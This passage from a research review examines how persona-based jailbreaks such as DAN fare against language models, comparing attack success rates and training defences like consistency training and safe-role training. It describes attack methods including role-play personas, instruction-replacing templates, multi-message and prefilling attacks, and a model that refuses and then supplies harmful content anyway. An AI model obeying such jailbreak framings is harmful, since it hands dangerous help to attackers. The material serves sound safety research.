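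OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer test, which uses a fixed set of prompts about biological threats, violence and cybersecurity. The prompts were written by attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models. The company ran them without the filters it uses in its products, so the results reflect the model alone. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison favours Astra because the attackers had practised on older models.

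Results differ widely between developers. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that jailbreaks almost never worked on Claude models but succeeded 45.33% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a Chinese model that was already weak on plain requests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Doubao 1.8, another Chinese model, scored 82.09% for safety on standard benchmarks but 31.43% under attack. The report lists role play among the framings that often override its safeguards. The report's project page adds that models often withstood fixed templates but remained highly susceptible to conversations that approach a harmful goal in steps.

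The networking company Cisco found the same gap in 2026. On Claude Opus 4.5, attacks in a single message succeeded 2.19% of the time and attacks over several messages succeeded 11.16% of the time. On GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Six fixed templates, DAN among them (Franco) | 0.17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 0.04% |
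| Claude Opus 4.5 | Single-message attacks (Cisco) | 2.19% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same | 2.74% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Most successful tenth of StrongREJECT techniques (Promptfoo, quoting OpenAI) | about 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity jailbreaks (OpenAI) | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Jailbreak attacks (*ForesightSafety Bench*) | 45.33% |

The rows come from tests with different questions, attacks and judges, so only rows from the same test are comparable. Only the first two rows give much evidence about DAN.

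### DAN on small open models

DAN still sometimes works on small open models, particularly after further training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless material such as school maths problems and legal questions, then attacked it with five StrongREJECT templates. One was a DAN prompt much like the original, and another simply told the model to role-play an unrestricted assistant.

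The five templates together succeeded between 6.8% and 12.4% of the time, depending on the training method and material. With standard supervised fine-tuning, DAN's success rose with more training. It rose much less with ORPO, a method that also trains the model to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. A company that adapts an open model to its own business can therefore weaken the developer's patch without training on any harmful examples.

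### Ordinary roles can raise or lower success

On a simple version of the character-bound account, any character other than the Assistant weakens refusals. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, because they kept each jailbreak fixed and changed only the character. An "operational state" is the condition that earlier instructions, here the system prompt, put a model in.

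The researchers tested three automated attacks on seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. PAIR has a language model rewrite a prompt after each refusal, LAA tunes a prompt using the probabilities the target model assigns to words, and AutoDAN evolves human-written jailbreaks. The researchers prepared each attack on 50 harmful requests without a personality prompt, then sent the same text to the same model under each of five system prompts, one for each "Big Five" personality trait. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

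| Model and attack | No personality | Conscientious | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2% | 58% | 10% |
| Llama-2-13B, LAA | 14% | 14% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90% | 86% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 42% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 8% | 8% | 18% |

The agreeable personality made AutoDAN far less successful on Llama-3.1-8B and more successful on Mistral-7B. The conscientious personality raised LAA's success on Llama-2-7B by 56 points but had no effect on AutoDAN's success on the same model. Without a jailbreak, no model complied with the harmful requests under any personality.

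Park and colleagues stress that at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack. That count means little, because each pair had five personalities that could beat the default. If the five personalities and the default were all equally likely to have the highest success rate, a personality would have it in about 17.5 of the 21 pairs. The size and direction of the individual changes are better evidence.

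The researchers also tried 15 role prompts that users shared in a public collection. The prompts assign ordinary jobs, such as English tutor or data analyst, and none describes a character free of the rules. With LAA, all 15 raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. On Llama-2-13B, which started at 14%, 11 roles raised the rate, one left it unchanged and three lowered it. The data analyst prompt had a success rate of 74% on Llama-2-7B and 12% on Llama-2-13B.

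Lu and colleagues' ordering of personas, from consultants to bards, fits the larger model fairly well. A philosophy tutor (64%), a creative writing coach (48%) and a game master (44%) weakened its safety most, while a performance engineer (4%) and a frontend developer (6%) made it safer. But on Llama-2-7B, the data analyst weakened safety more than the game master did, contrary to that ordering.

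Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them on Llama-2-13B with LAA. The traits kept the same order from most to least harmful, and the choice of trait explained about 74% of the variation in success, which is evidence that the model responded to the character described and not just to particular words. But wording also mattered, since the paraphrases averaged a higher success rate than the original prompt for every trait. The original agreeable prompt had lowered success from 14% to 6%, but its paraphrases averaged 18.4%.

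The most dramatic result did not recur on two other sets of harmful requests, where LAA never succeeded on Llama-2-7B under any personality. For those sets, the researchers used a simpler judge that looked for refusal phrases. Some of the falls in attack success elsewhere may have little to do with character, since an attack tuned to a model with no system prompt could become less effective when one is added.

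The simple claim is wrong even for small models with weak safety training. A character can weaken refusals, strengthen them or leave them alone, depending on the model and the attack. A weaker claim still holds, that the character affects how well refusals hold up under pressure. Park and colleagues found that the rates for the six conditions on Llama-2-13B closely followed the model's average position along a direction in its activations that separated successful attacks from failed ones (a correlation of 0.94). This doesn't show that the position caused the refusals, but it suggests that a test of patch transfer needs many unseen characters, because a single one could raise or lower attack success for reasons unrelated to the patch.

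### Characters the developers have not seen

No published study appears to have tested the large commercial models of 2026 with a newly invented "no rules" character that keeps DAN's commands unchanged. Researchers have tested newly generated characters on small open models, but those models also have weaker safety training.

Franco's persuasion attack comes closest on commercial models. An uncensored language model rewrote each harmful request once, using strategies such as appeals to authority, hypothetical scenarios and role play. These new prompts succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the eighteenfold rise from Fable 5.

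The figures combine all the persuasion strategies, so there is no separate rate for role play. Many of the framings that worked on Fable 5.1 seem to have assigned a role to the user instead of the chatbot. Franco mentions a researcher studying coercion, a compliance team modelling fraud and a novelist writing a violent scene. The chatbot can answer all of these people as itself, and the character-bound account explains little about such prompts.

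At least one well-known jailbreaker has also moved on from named characters. Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards with prompts involving several agents, SecurityWeek reported.

Researchers could fill this gap with little new tooling. Franco's toolkit already wraps requests in a DAN template, so they could add templates that describe a new character in both the old wording and new wording, and run them with harmless requests too.

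### Why the old names stopped working

Developers may have patched the old prompts one by one, trained on more varied attacks, or built models that judge requests better. Published evidence supports all three explanations to some extent, and the evidence for varied training is the most direct.

OpenAI's account supports the first. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and retests. It also says that it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many requests. OpenAI also checked that Astra resisted jailbreaks from previous testing periods. DAN is famous enough to be an obvious candidate for such checks, but OpenAI doesn't list the prompts.

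Separate patches would protect a model better against familiar prompts than new ones. Franco's results fit this pattern. Fresh persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often as the fixed templates on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5. But the attacker wrote a persuasive prompt for each request, while the templates stayed the same, so persuasion might have been the stronger attack even against a model trained on neither.

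The evidence for broader training comes from attacks that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. Half of the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. If the 91.5% refusal rate comes from one of these tests, as seems likely, Astra refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar attacker's prompts, even if it refused all the others. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several messages, which OpenAI says were quite different from those used in training. This is good evidence that protection can carry over to new attacks. The evidence is weaker for new characters, because OpenAI describes the prompts by topic and by who wrote them, and doesn't say whether they ask the model to play a character.

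The best evidence that better judgement of requests helps models resist jailbreaks is Cisco's test of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The success rate of multi-message attacks was 44.83 points lower with the model's reasoning mode on, in which it works through a problem before answering. Everything else in the test stayed the same, so neither a new patch nor extra training between versions can explain the difference. OpenAI also says that reasoning helps its models apply its policies and resist attempts to get around them. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. A model that had only learned to refuse unusual prompts would be unlikely to improve on both, though OpenAI's test did not put the harmless requests inside persona prompts.

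New safety training has not always produced a visible gain. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method called safe-completion instead of training based mainly on refusals. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* notes that GPT-5's StrongREJECT results were similar to those of the older o3 and GPT-4o, and that several groups soon reported jailbreaks.

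Some of Fable 5.1's failures also count against better judgement as a general explanation. Franco read a sample of the persuasion replies that all five judges had rated harmful, and about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. Typically, these replies rejected the story around the request and then supplied what the user had asked for, which is close to the opposite of what the request-based account predicts. In one case, Fable 5.1 called the request emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

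## Training a model to refuse under 100 characters

Li and colleagues trained two small open models to refuse harmful requests while playing 100 different characters, then tested them with characters from another source. Because they did the training themselves, they knew exactly which characters it covered. This is the closest any published experiment has come to measuring whether training a model to refuse under some personas also protects it against others.

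They call the method Persona-Invariant Alignment. It aims to meet the invariance condition in their structural separation hypothesis, under which a character may change the model's tone and vocabulary but should not change the chance of a safe reply to a harmful request. Pang and colleagues instead train safety into one particular character.

### How the consistency term works

The two models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both already refused nearly every harmful request on most benchmarks when the prompt didn't include a character. For each harmful request, Li and colleagues trained the model to make its reply in character more like its reply without one.

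This requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Li and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities P and Q over the same outcomes *x*, it is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over *x* of P(*x*) × ln(P(*x*) / Q(*x*))

The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical, and it grows when Q gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under P.

In an invented example with only two outcomes, a model refuses a plain request 95% of the time and complies 5% of the time. When it plays a trickster, it refuses 20% of the time and complies 80% of the time. The divergence is

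0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.80) ≈ 1.48 − 0.14 = 1.34

If training raises the trickster's refusals to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.02. At 95% it is zero.

The consistency term is the average of this divergence over characters *p* and harmful requests *q*:

consistency term = average over *p*, *q* of D_KL(π(· | *q*) ‖ π(· | *p*, *q*))

Here π(· | *q*) is the model's probabilities for its reply to the plain request, and π(· | *p*, *q*) is its probabilities for its reply in character. In practice the term compares predictions of the next word rather than two distinct outcomes.

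A model could also reduce the divergence by becoming as compliant without a character as it is with one. Li and colleagues prevent this by using the reply without a character as a fixed target, so the divergence term changes only the reply in character.

The order of P and Q matters, since swapping them in the example gives 1.91 instead of 1.34. Li and colleagues justify the method with a bound that uses the swapped order. The bound limits the mutual information between character and reply, which is how much you learn about the reply by knowing the character. However, they train with the original order, because the swapped one tends to make a model settle on a single safe reply. The bound therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

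Consistency alone does not make a model safe, because a model that complies with a harmful request asked plainly will learn to comply in character too. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, warn that such training can make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly. Li and colleagues instead add two other kinds of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better of two replies more likely relative to the worse one. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless requests is meant to keep the model useful.

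### The training data and the test

The training set has 35,000 examples. Of these, 10,000 pair a harmful request, made under one of the 100 characters, with a safe and an unsafe reply. Another 10,000 have the same format but no character. The other 15,000 are harmless, though some look harmful. Li and colleagues had a larger model rewrite the answers to a third of the harmless examples in a random character, so that the models being trained would not learn to treat every character as a sign of harm.

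Each of the 100 characters had drawn unsafe replies at least 60% of the time, took up fewer than 120 tokens and differed in meaning from the others. Unlike DAN, a typical one is a short sketch of a personality, such as a morally flexible trickster, with no points system or list of orders about policy. If such a character weakens refusals, the main reason can't be the commands that Wei and colleagues blame for DAN's success.

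The test characters were generated by a different method and from a different starting set, which was based on personality types. Li and colleagues combined them with harmful requests from seven benchmarks. Without the new training, both models often complied when given these characters.

| Version of the model | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Harmless requests refused, Qwen | Harmless requests refused, Llama |
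|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 30.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| DPO | 44.7% | 15.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 33.6% | 24.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Self-evaluation | 21.7% | 8.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Self-RedTeam | 34.0% | 20.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Full method without the consistency term | 9.9% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
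| Full method | 5.4% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

SmoothLLM answers several randomly altered copies of a prompt, self-evaluation has a model check the reply for harm, and Self-RedTeam trains a model by having it attack itself. The self-evaluation figure for Llama should probably be higher, because the seven underlying scores average 9.0%.

The full method did best on both models, but training without the consistency term still achieved about 92% of the full reduction in attack success on each. These results don't support Li and colleagues' claim that the term is essential. The term also reduced needless refusals. On one set of harmless requests, Qwen refused 25% without it and 16% with it.

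### How far the protection reached

The experiment doesn't give an exact figure for patch transfer, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the 100 training characters still worked afterwards. It does allow a rough lower limit. On Qwen, the 35 strongest characters from the search that produced the training set had an average success rate of 74.7% on the same seven benchmarks. Suppose the training characters started no higher than that and fell all the way to zero. Transfer would then be

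(0.601 − 0.054) / (0.747 − 0) ≈ 0.73

If the training characters kept some of their success, the true figure is higher. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.41, but its test characters began at 30.2%, so the value could not have exceeded 0.50. Either way, most of the protection from a patch trained on many characters carried over to unseen ones.

Li and colleagues also tested the trained models on some of the benchmarks without any character. If the invariance condition holds, the success rates with and without a character should be about equal.

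| Benchmark, after training | Qwen, plain | Qwen, new characters | Llama, plain | Llama, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6.5% | 5.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| DAN | 14.0% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 13.3% |

On HarmBench the condition holds. On the other two, a character still raises success, most of all for Llama on the DAN benchmark.

The DAN benchmark consists of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. Li and colleagues used each one as the request, so the model received a new character wrapped around an old jailbreak, which often had its own character. These combinations produced the highest remaining success rates, 17.6% on Qwen and 13.3% on Llama. Being consistent across characters doesn't help when the teacher also complies. For Qwen, most of the remaining success comes from the old jailbreaks themselves, which succeeded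 14.0% of the time with no character added.

The old jailbreaks did become less effective, though. Sent on their own, they succeeded 32.9% of the time on the original Qwen and 13.3% on the original Llama. Training on short personality sketches, together with ordinary safety training, more than halved both rates.

### Harmless requests and role play

The trained models refused more harmless requests, but they did not refuse to play characters. On CharacterEval, a benchmark of role-playing ability, Qwen's average for staying in character fell from 2.833 to 2.823 and Llama's from 2.692 to 2.632. The scores for conversation and appeal fell by less than 0.05 or not at all. This is good evidence that the models had not learned a blanket rule against personas.

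None of the harmless-request benchmarks combine a request with one of the hostile test characters, for example by asking the trickster to add 1 and 1. A model that had learned to treat sinister characters as a reason to refuse could pass every test in the paper and still refuse an innocent question from a user who was writing a villain.

Other abilities mostly stayed the same, but Qwen's score on a set of school science questions fell from 66.9% to 59.3%. It fell about as much under plain DPO and plain fine-tuning, so the consistency term was not the cause.

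### What the comparison can't settle

The version without the consistency term was trained on the same persona pairs as the full method, so comparing the two is a fair test of that term. Li and colleagues don't state what data the plain DPO and plain fine-tuning baselines used, which matters a lot for patch transfer.

The fine-tuning baseline achieved 88% of the full method's reduction on Qwen and 91% on Llama. If it had no persona data, most of the protection would come from general refusal training, and the 100 characters would have added little. The same general tightening also makes AIM's decline on GPT-4 harder to interpret. If the baseline did have persona data, the table doesn't show what the same safety training would have done without it. Li and colleagues did not report a version of the full method with all the characters removed, which would show how much the characters contributed.

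The test characters may also have been less unfamiliar to the model than they seem. Li and colleagues presented every character in the same frame: a short instruction to answer as the assigned persona, the character's description, and then the question. A model that had learned to refuse based on this frame would block new characters as well as old ones, as the wording-bound account predicts for a new character in old wording. The harmless examples with characters should have discouraged the model from simply refusing every prompt in this frame. Li and colleagues could test whether the frame matters by introducing the same characters in other ways.

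Finally, nobody searched for characters that could jailbreak the finished models. Li and colleagues generated the test characters with a different model, Qwen3-Max. The reported 5% is therefore the success rate of a fixed set of characters, whereas DAN's users kept rewriting the prompt until it worked.

### An attacker that practises on the finished model

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching a model to treat a jailbroken request like the plain one. They ran a search against the finished models, but used general jailbreaks instead of a set of personas.

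In the older method, which Irpan and colleagues also used, the model first answers the plain requests and is then trained to give those same fixed answers to the jailbroken versions. In the new method, the model writes a new answer to the jailbroken request at every training step, so it trains on its current mistakes. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the plain request and scores how likely it would have been to write each word of that answer. Training reduces the disagreement between the two models.

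Han and colleagues trained the models on 100 harmful requests, using jailbroken versions from Peng and colleagues' public data sets. Many of these jailbreaks present the request as fiction or role play. Before this training, the three models failed 32% to 38% of the time on 100 other requests with ready-made jailbreaks. Both kinds of training cut this to 4% or less.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each finished model, rewarding it when the model gave a harmful answer. The attacker succeeded on about 97% of the test requests against the untrained models. With the older training, it succeeded on 12% against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% with the new training. The paper's abstract gives the older method's average defence rate as 87%, but the detailed results imply about 95%, so the size of the gap between the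 two methods is uncertain.

The Qwen3-4B results are especially relevant to persona prompts because no ready-made jailbreak worked on the model after the older training, yet an attacker that practised on it succeeded 12% of the time. Li and colleagues' 5% could hide a similar weakness. The new training held up against this attacker, so a model can learn to ignore a jailbreak's framing in a way that is hard to undo by rewording. However, the attacker had a fixed number of attempts to learn, and it may have been less inventive than a determined person.

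Irpan and colleagues used the older method to train a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on jailbreaks that included role play. On one set of harmful requests, with a mix of seen and unseen jailbreaks, attack success fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model then answered only 75.5% of harmless requests chosen because they look harmful. With a method that matches the model's internal activations instead of its words, it answered 88.3% of them, but average attack success was 38.1%, compared with 5.7% for the older method. Irpan and colleagues did not add examples to discourage needless refusals, and they expect that doing so would help.

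### Training on a single character

Li and colleagues always used 100 characters, so their results can't show whether one would have been enough. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained on one, Adolf Hitler. Their characters were 44 famous figures, 24 of them villains.

The attack gives the model a series of biographical facts about a person, such as a birthplace or a favourite food. No single fact is harmful, but as they add up the model starts to answer as that person. With 32 facts, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted villains' identities 93% of the time, and its answers to two questions about power scored 11 out of 100 for safety. It adopted harmless figures' identities just as often, but its answers stayed safe, averaging 90.

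Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler, each paired with the model's own answer to the same question without the facts, and on 200 ordinary instructions. The fine-tuned model adopted none of the 44 identities and scored 100 for every one of them. Training on facts about Gandhi instead gave the same result. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model learned not to take on any character from biographical facts.

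With the safety score in place of attack success, transfer from Hitler to the other 23 villains is

(100 − 12.7) / (100 − 0) ≈ 0.87

which is the highest value possible, since the unseen villains started at 12.7. On its face this is strong evidence against the character-bound account, because a patch for one character protected against all the rest.

However, the test has a serious flaw because Gautam and colleagues drew the training questions from a pool of 19 that included all four test questions. The model may have memorised how to answer "What is your name?" and the other three, which would explain its perfect scores for every character. The test also included no forbidden requests, so it shows whether the model changed its identity, not whether it would have helped with a crime.

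The training method also made a large difference. A method that matches internal activations stopped the model from becoming Hitler, Saddam Hussein or Muammar Gaddafi, but the model still became Attila the Hun every time. Transfer, calculated the same way, is about 0.54. Gautam and colleagues suggest that this method reacted to ideology, which is mostly missing from a list of facts about Attila. Each character's score is based on only a few answers, but the pattern fits a patch that is partly specific to the character.

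Their broader results show that consistency training does not always help. On a Gemma model of the same size, training on jailbreaks left attack success at 51%, compared with 49% before. Training the model to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers raised jailbreak success to 87%, perhaps because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure.

### Training on one kind of jailbreak

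Other researchers have left whole kinds of jailbreak out of training, rather than single characters. *TRIDENT* (2025) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a single tactic, such as rephrasing requests in the past tense, with one trained on many tactics. The tests included persona modulation, in which the attacker gives the model a character likely to comply. The model trained on many tactics was the safest. Training on one tactic also made unfamiliar ones less successful, apparently because the tactics resemble one another.

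*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) derived a direction in a model's activations from one kind of jailbreak and subtracted it while the model processed other kinds. On two of the four models tested, one such direction stopped every jailbreak that had previously worked, and on the other two it stopped all but 1%. Although this method changes activations rather than training the model, the result suggests that a patch for one kind of jailbreak could disable a mechanism that many kinds rely on.

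A small patch can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1 on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts made it reject 98.7% of attacks, most of them of kinds not in the training data, but it answered only 4.4% of harmless prompts. The attack results alone would make transfer look almost perfect. The paper's own method adjusts the strength of some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. With the same 30 prompts, the model rejected 99.6% of attacks and still answered 98% of harmless prompts.

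The clearest figures for a patch trained on one family come from attacks without personas. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) studied text injection, in which a planted sentence names one of the model's options. Training against one family of these attacks cut its success by 22.1 points and that of a second family by 17.9, a transfer of about 0.81. The success of attacks built on unusual Unicode characters fell by only 2.2 points. The protection carried over to attacks of the same form, a sentence naming an option, even when the template differed. If persona prompts behave the same way, a patch for DAN should protect against other characters introduced with the same kind of orders, but do little against a character introduced through a list of harmless facts.

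## Training safety into a character of its own

Li and colleagues trained models to refuse no matter which character they play. Pang and colleagues instead trained small models to be one consistently principled character, which they call a safe role, and included no persona prompts in the training data.

If refusals belong to a character, as the character-bound account holds, giving that character firmer values might help it withstand a persona prompt. But a persona prompt asks the model to be someone else, and the model might drop an assistant with firm values as easily as a bland one. The experiment tests whether firmer values help, which is an open question.

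### Questionnaires, everyday scenes and refusals

Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, wrote a profile of a fictional person who is honest, kind, polite and competent at almost everything a chatbot does. Pang and colleagues then gathered 609 questions: 300 statements from a Big Five personality test, 60 items from a Myers-Briggs test and 249 questions from the World Values Survey. They chose questionnaires because different characters answer them differently. They express this with Bayes' rule, where *R* is the role, *Q* the question and *A* the answer:

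P(*R* | *Q*, *A*) = P(*A* | *Q*, *R*) × P(*R*) / P(*A* | *Q*)

In an invented example, there are ten equally likely characters. The safe one gives a certain answer 80% of the time, and each of the others gives it 10% of the time. The overall chance of that answer is 17%, so hearing it raises the probability that the safe character is speaking from 10% to 0.08 / 0.17, or about 47%. If all ten would give the same answer, as they would to an arithmetic question, the probability stays at 10%.

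Qwen3-Max answered the questions in character, and the researchers had it rewrite answers that scored poorly for consistency. Qwen3-Max also turned the questions into everyday scenes, because a model trained only on questionnaires might just learn to fill them in. For example, a statement about making friends easily became a question about a newcomer whom a neighbour invites to a small gathering.

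The last part of the training data was 240 harmful questions, 135 in Chinese and 105 in English, paired with refusals in the character's voice. When asked how to force employees to sign illegal contracts, the character appeals to professional ethics and human dignity as well as the law. The character's profile never appears in the data, so the model has to learn the character from the answers.

The comparison model had ordinary refusal training on the same amount of text, to within 0.3%. Its data combined 258 general conversations with the same 240 harmful questions, answered with standard refusals. Those refusals made up 9% of the text but nearly half of the examples, because the general conversations were long. In the safe-role data, refusals were about a sixth of the examples.

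The two sets therefore differ in content as well as character. One contains many statements about values, and its refusals give moral reasons. Pang and colleagues did not try the in-character refusals together with ordinary conversations, a test that would have shown how much the reasons alone contributed.

### The gap that ordinary training left

Pang and colleagues started with a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had received no post-training. It answered 59.30% of plain harmful questions and 66.58% of those placed in jailbreak templates. The templates made little difference because the model had few refusals for them to undo.

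After ordinary refusal training, the model answered 5 of 285 plain questions (1.75%) and 352 of 1,170 questions with templates (30.09%). Testing only plain questions would have made the training look almost perfect.

Finished chatbots show the same gap. In *JailBench*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 540 harmful questions in Chinese. The average attack success rate was 3.2% for the plain questions and 59.0% when the researchers added templates. The rate for InternLM2-chat-7B rose from 0% to 51.2%.

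The safe-role version of Llama answered 0.70% of the plain questions and 13.68% with templates, less than half the rate after ordinary training. Patch transfer can be adapted to this case by treating the plain questions as the patched prompts and the templates as the unseen ones:

- Ordinary training: (0.6658 − 0.3009) / (0.5930 − 0.0175) ≈ 0.63
- Safe-role training: (0.6658 − 0.1368) / (0.5930 − 0.0070) ≈ 0.90

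The gap after ordinary training fits both the character-bound and the wording-bound accounts, since a template changes the character and the text together. The difference between the two models is more informative, because both learned to refuse the same 240 questions and neither trained on templates. The wording-bound account therefore doesn't obviously explain why one did so much better. This is moderate evidence that character matters, weakened by the other differences in the data.

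### Where the safe role did not help

The result for Llama did not hold for every model. These are the rates for the English questions:

| Model | Templates, before training | Plain, ordinary | Templates, ordinary | Plain, safe role | Templates, safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.58% | 1.75% | 30.09% | 0.70% | 13.68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.75% | 1.75% | 3.93% | 0.70% | 1.45% |
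| LRC-4B | 70.34% | 0.00% | 59.74% | 0.00% | 48.38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.68% | 0.35% | 26.15% | 0.70% | 27.01% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61.45% | 0.00% | 51.28% | 0.00% | 55.30% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.18% | 0.00% | 1.28% | 0.00% | 7.18% |

The first four are base models, although LRC-4B inherited some safe behaviour from the chat model its makers used to train it. The two Instruct models had already been through post-training.

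On Qwen2.5-3B, the two kinds of training were effectively tied, ten answers apart out of 1,170. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ordinary training cut the number of answers from 84 to 15, while safe-role training left it at 84. On the Chinese templates, safe-role training lowered that model's rate from 27.22% to 10.46%, but ordinary training lowered it to 3.24%.

Ordinary training's advantage on Qwen3-4B-Instruct probably came partly from making the model refuse more questions in general. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, the model fully answered 56.8% after ordinary training and 66.4% after safe-role training. On Llama, safe-role training led the model to answer more of the harmless questions than ordinary training did (54.0% against 30.0%) and fewer of the harmful ones. But XSTest is limited in the same way as the tests that Li and colleagues used, because it asks its questions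 without a hostile character.

### What the templates contain

The 30.09% success rate covers more than persona prompts. The English templates come from the eleven largest families in the survey by Shen and colleagues. Several of these families centre on a character, including DAN, AIM and an "evil twin", but Developer Mode does not, and neither do two others, one that replaces the developer's instructions with new guidelines and one that claims the conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules.

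Pang and colleagues do not break the results down by family. If they sampled the families evenly, those three would supply about 27% of the prompts. In the extreme case, those three families could account for nearly all of Llama's 30.09% even if DAN and AIM never succeeded. That is unlikely, but the published figures can't rule it out.

The Chinese templates are no better for isolating personas, because they are not restricted to characters. Liu, Cui and colleagues translated templates from earlier jailbreak research, had ChatGPT write imitations, and kept the 20 most effective of more than 1,000.

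### Forcing the first words of the reply

Pang and colleagues also tried a prefilling attack, which uses no character. The attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, announcing the requested answer, and the model has to continue from there. This exploits the fact that safety training tends to act mainly on the first few words of a reply.

| Model | Ordinary, plain | Ordinary, prefilled | Safe role, plain | Safe role, prefilled |
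|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.14% | 42.64% | 0.92% | 16.54% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.49% | 65.12% | 1.09% | 23.28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.95% | 41.28% | 1.15% | 19.59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.34% | 17.24% | 0.16% | 28.58% |

The figures are averages over three sets of harmful questions. On the base models, the safe-role versions recovered from a compliant opening far more often. Wei and colleagues' explanation of DAN prompts also relies on a response's opening words, so this recovery may account for part of Llama's improvement with templates. In that case, the safe role would have helped by making refusals depend less on those words, whether or not the character was harder to displace.

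Safe-role training halved the success rate of prefilling attacks on Qwen2.5-3B but made no difference to the success rate of jailbreak templates. Learning to recover from a bad opening is therefore not enough to stop the templates, which must also work in some other way.

### Capability, prior training and a steady personality

Pang and colleagues give two reasons for the uneven results. They argue that a model must be capable enough to infer a character's principles from its answers, and point out that Qwen2.5-3B fitted the safe-role data less well than the ordinary data throughout training. They also argue that a chat model already has a settled way of behaving, which the new character has to replace.

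Gemma 2 2B is a problem for the capability explanation. It is the smallest of the six models, and before training it averaged 63.7% on nine tests of general ability, compared with 68.9% for Qwen2.5-3B. Yet the safe role clearly worked better than ordinary training for Gemma.

The researchers also measured how steady each model's personality was. They gave the models a different personality questionnaire and calculated the entropy of the probabilities *p* that a model assigned to the five possible answers:

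entropy = − sum over answers *i* of *p*(*i*) × log *p*(*i*)

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer, and highest when all five answers are equally likely. If a steady character made the models safe, those with lower entropy should gain more from the safe role. Llama fits this pattern, as its entropy fell from 1.13 to 0.65. But Qwen2.5-3B's entropy fell almost as far, from 1.15 to 0.73, with no gain over ordinary training on the templates. Gemma answered the fewest harmful questions even though its entropy hardly moved, from 1.04 to 1.00. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a steady good character from a steady bad one.

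The explanation from prior training has more support. Qwen3-4B-Instruct began with an entropy of only 0.20, and safe-role training raised it to 0.91. The training seems to have disrupted an established personality without replacing it with an equally settled one. *Beware of Your Po! Measuring and Mitigating AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports a related danger, that fine-tuning three chat models for role play made them less safe, by an amount that depended on the character's traits.

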